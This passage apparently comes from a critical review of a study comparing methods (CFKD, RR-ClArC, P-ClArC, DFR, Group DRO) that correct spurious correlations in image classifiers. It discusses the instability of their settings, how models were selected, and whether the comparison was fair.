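On Camelyon17, only SCE improved on the uncorrected network, and two of the older tools made it worse. The control in the second row uses the same diffusion model as SCE to vary the images but doesn't target the base model's errors, and most of the gain disappears. More generated images alone therefore can't explain CFKD's results.

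The teacher's labels matter too. In an experiment on Squares, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random, and the model fell to chance performance. Using a person, an automatic check of which pixels had changed, or a network trained on unbiased data as the teacher improved the base model, and the network worked best. But the correlation in this experiment was about 80%, much weaker than the 98% in the eight-example datasets, and people can easily tell a dark square from a bright one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well a person would do with ambiguous tissue images.

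### Penalising reliance on the spurious feature

RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), which Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues introduced in *From Hope to Safety* (2023), adds no images. It first estimates the direction in which the spurious feature changes the activations at some layer of the network. The estimate that Delzer and Bender prefer comes down to a difference between two means:

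$$v = \bar a_{\text{with}} - \bar a_{\text{without}}$$

Both means come from images of the same class, so that the core feature doesn't affect the direction. The method then freezes the network up to that layer and fine-tunes the rest with an extra penalty. Leaving out optional class weights, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\, \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The term in brackets measures how much the output $f(a)$ changes when the activations move slightly along $v$. The penalty is zero when the output no longer responds to the spurious feature.

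The penalty can still have a gradient when the loss has saturated, because a network that has memorised its minority images still responds to the background or the watermark. P-ClArC uses the same kind of direction, but it inserts a layer that removes the component along $v$ from every image's activations, then fine-tunes the later layers.

Both methods need few minority examples in principle, since they estimate only one direction. But in the symmetric datasets, one of the two means comes from eight images and the other from 392. If both groups vary equally, the eight images account for 98% of the sampling variance in $v$, and a single unusual image contributes an eighth of their mean. The asymmetric datasets are easier in this respect because one class has 200 images with each value of the spurious feature, so the direction can be estimated much more reliably from that class.

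RR-ClArC had a higher AGA than Group DRO on every dataset except asymmetric Camelyon17, where its AGA was slightly below that of the uncorrected network. On asymmetric Squares it reached an AGA of 92.4% and a WGA of 81.0%, beating even CFKD, and its decision boundary was close to the ideal one. It also avoided the loss of majority accuracy that Group DRO had on Squares.

#### Why its results are unstable

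RR-ClArC has many settings, including the layer, how $v$ is computed, the form of the penalty and its strength $\lambda$, which Delzer and Bender varied from 0.1 to ten million. Small changes could greatly alter the result, and settings that worked on the symmetric version of a dataset could fail on the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender chose the settings by validation AGA, with only two validation images in each minority group. On symmetric Squares, the three best models tied on validation AGA, so the published test score is the average of their test scores.

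A comparison with imperfect group labels shows how much this choice matters. The clustering tool SpRAy labelled symmetric Squares almost perfectly, with only one extra image in one group. RR-ClArC reached a WGA of 75.2% with those labels and 53.6% with the true labels. Such a small change in the labels can't plausibly explain a gap of more than 20 points.

On symmetric Smiling, where SpRAy's minority labels were mostly wrong, RR-ClArC's AGA dropped from 68.7% to 57.0%. Delzer and Bender examined the 20 models with the highest validation scores and found that the twelfth performed about as well on the test set as the best model trained with true labels. RR-ClArC had produced a good correction, but the mislabelled validation images led them to pick a worse one. On Follicles, SpRAy's labels reduced AGA from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

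*From Hope to Safety* covers part of this problem. It reports that the method needs a well-aligned direction and predicts that a strong penalty will do harm when that direction overlaps with useful features. It leaves open how to choose the layer. P-ClArC produced smaller but steadier gains, raising AGA on all nine datasets. Fine-tuning took only a minute or two, so P-ClArC is the easier method to try first when group labels are available.

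### How fair the comparison was

CFKD's teacher network learned from balanced data. If that dataset also had 800 training images, it contained 200 examples per group, 25 times as many as DFR and Group DRO had in each minority group. Anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the corrected one. The teacher stands in for a human expert, so CFKD's scores depend on the assumption that the expert would label the edited images about as well as the teacher does.

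Bender and colleagues also ran CFKD on data without the intended spurious correlation, and it still improved the network. They conclude that some of the gain must come from the teacher's knowledge of other, unknown confounders. DFR and Group DRO did not have this knowledge, so CFKD's lead overstates how much better it uses the same eight images.

A human teacher would also need to make 4,000 judgements, one for each of four edits to 1,000 training and validation images. If more real images were available, an expert could label 4,000 of those instead. If each minority group made up 1% of them, the expert would find about 40 new examples of each. CFKD makes more sense when no further images exist, as Delzer and Bender have in mind.

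The teacher also gave CFKD an advantage in model selection. Delzer and Bender selected the epoch by *feedback accuracy*, the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. There were 200 validation images with four edits of each, so this measure can use up to 800 judgements. DFR and Group DRO had to rely on two validation images per minority group. Some of CFKD's lead may come from better model selection rather than from the added training images.

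Other choices put CFKD at a disadvantage. It received no group labels, while the other four methods had perfect labels in the main comparison. Delzer and Bender ran only one round of editing and lacked the resources to search CFKD's settings as extensively as they did for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

DFR was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Delzer and Bender gave it no held-out examples because they wanted every method to start from the same base model and the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. DFR also kept its old last layer, and Group DRO started from an ERM-trained network, so the table at the start of this section compares the newer methods with weakened versions of both baselines.

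The results for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are better evidence of how much a method can learn from eight examples, because both had the same base models, images and group labels as DFR and Group DRO, and no teacher. Their higher AGA suggests that DFR and Group DRO missed useful information on most datasets, not only on Squares. On WGA, though, P-ClArC was no better than Group DRO on average, and RR-ClArC scored higher but had a much larger search over settings.

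The evidence for CFKD is also not fully independent. Delzer and Bender present their study as a test of recent methods that others had not comprehensively tested. That description fits RR-ClArC, which neither of them developed, better than it fits CFKD, which Bender helped introduce in a 2023 paper. Both also wrote the 2025 paper with colleagues. The CFKD scores in the 2025 and 2026 papers are identical on Follicles and all four symmetric datasets, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. The 2026 paper adds new evidence on CFKD only for the four asymmetric datasets, where CFKD gained 11 to 27 points on three and nothing on the fourth.

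CFKD's lead over DFR also shrinks when the base model is better. On Camelyon17, most of the lead disappeared when both methods started from UNI, the pretrained pathology model. CFKD's advantage may depend on starting from weak features, which practitioners could avoid if they have a good pretrained network.
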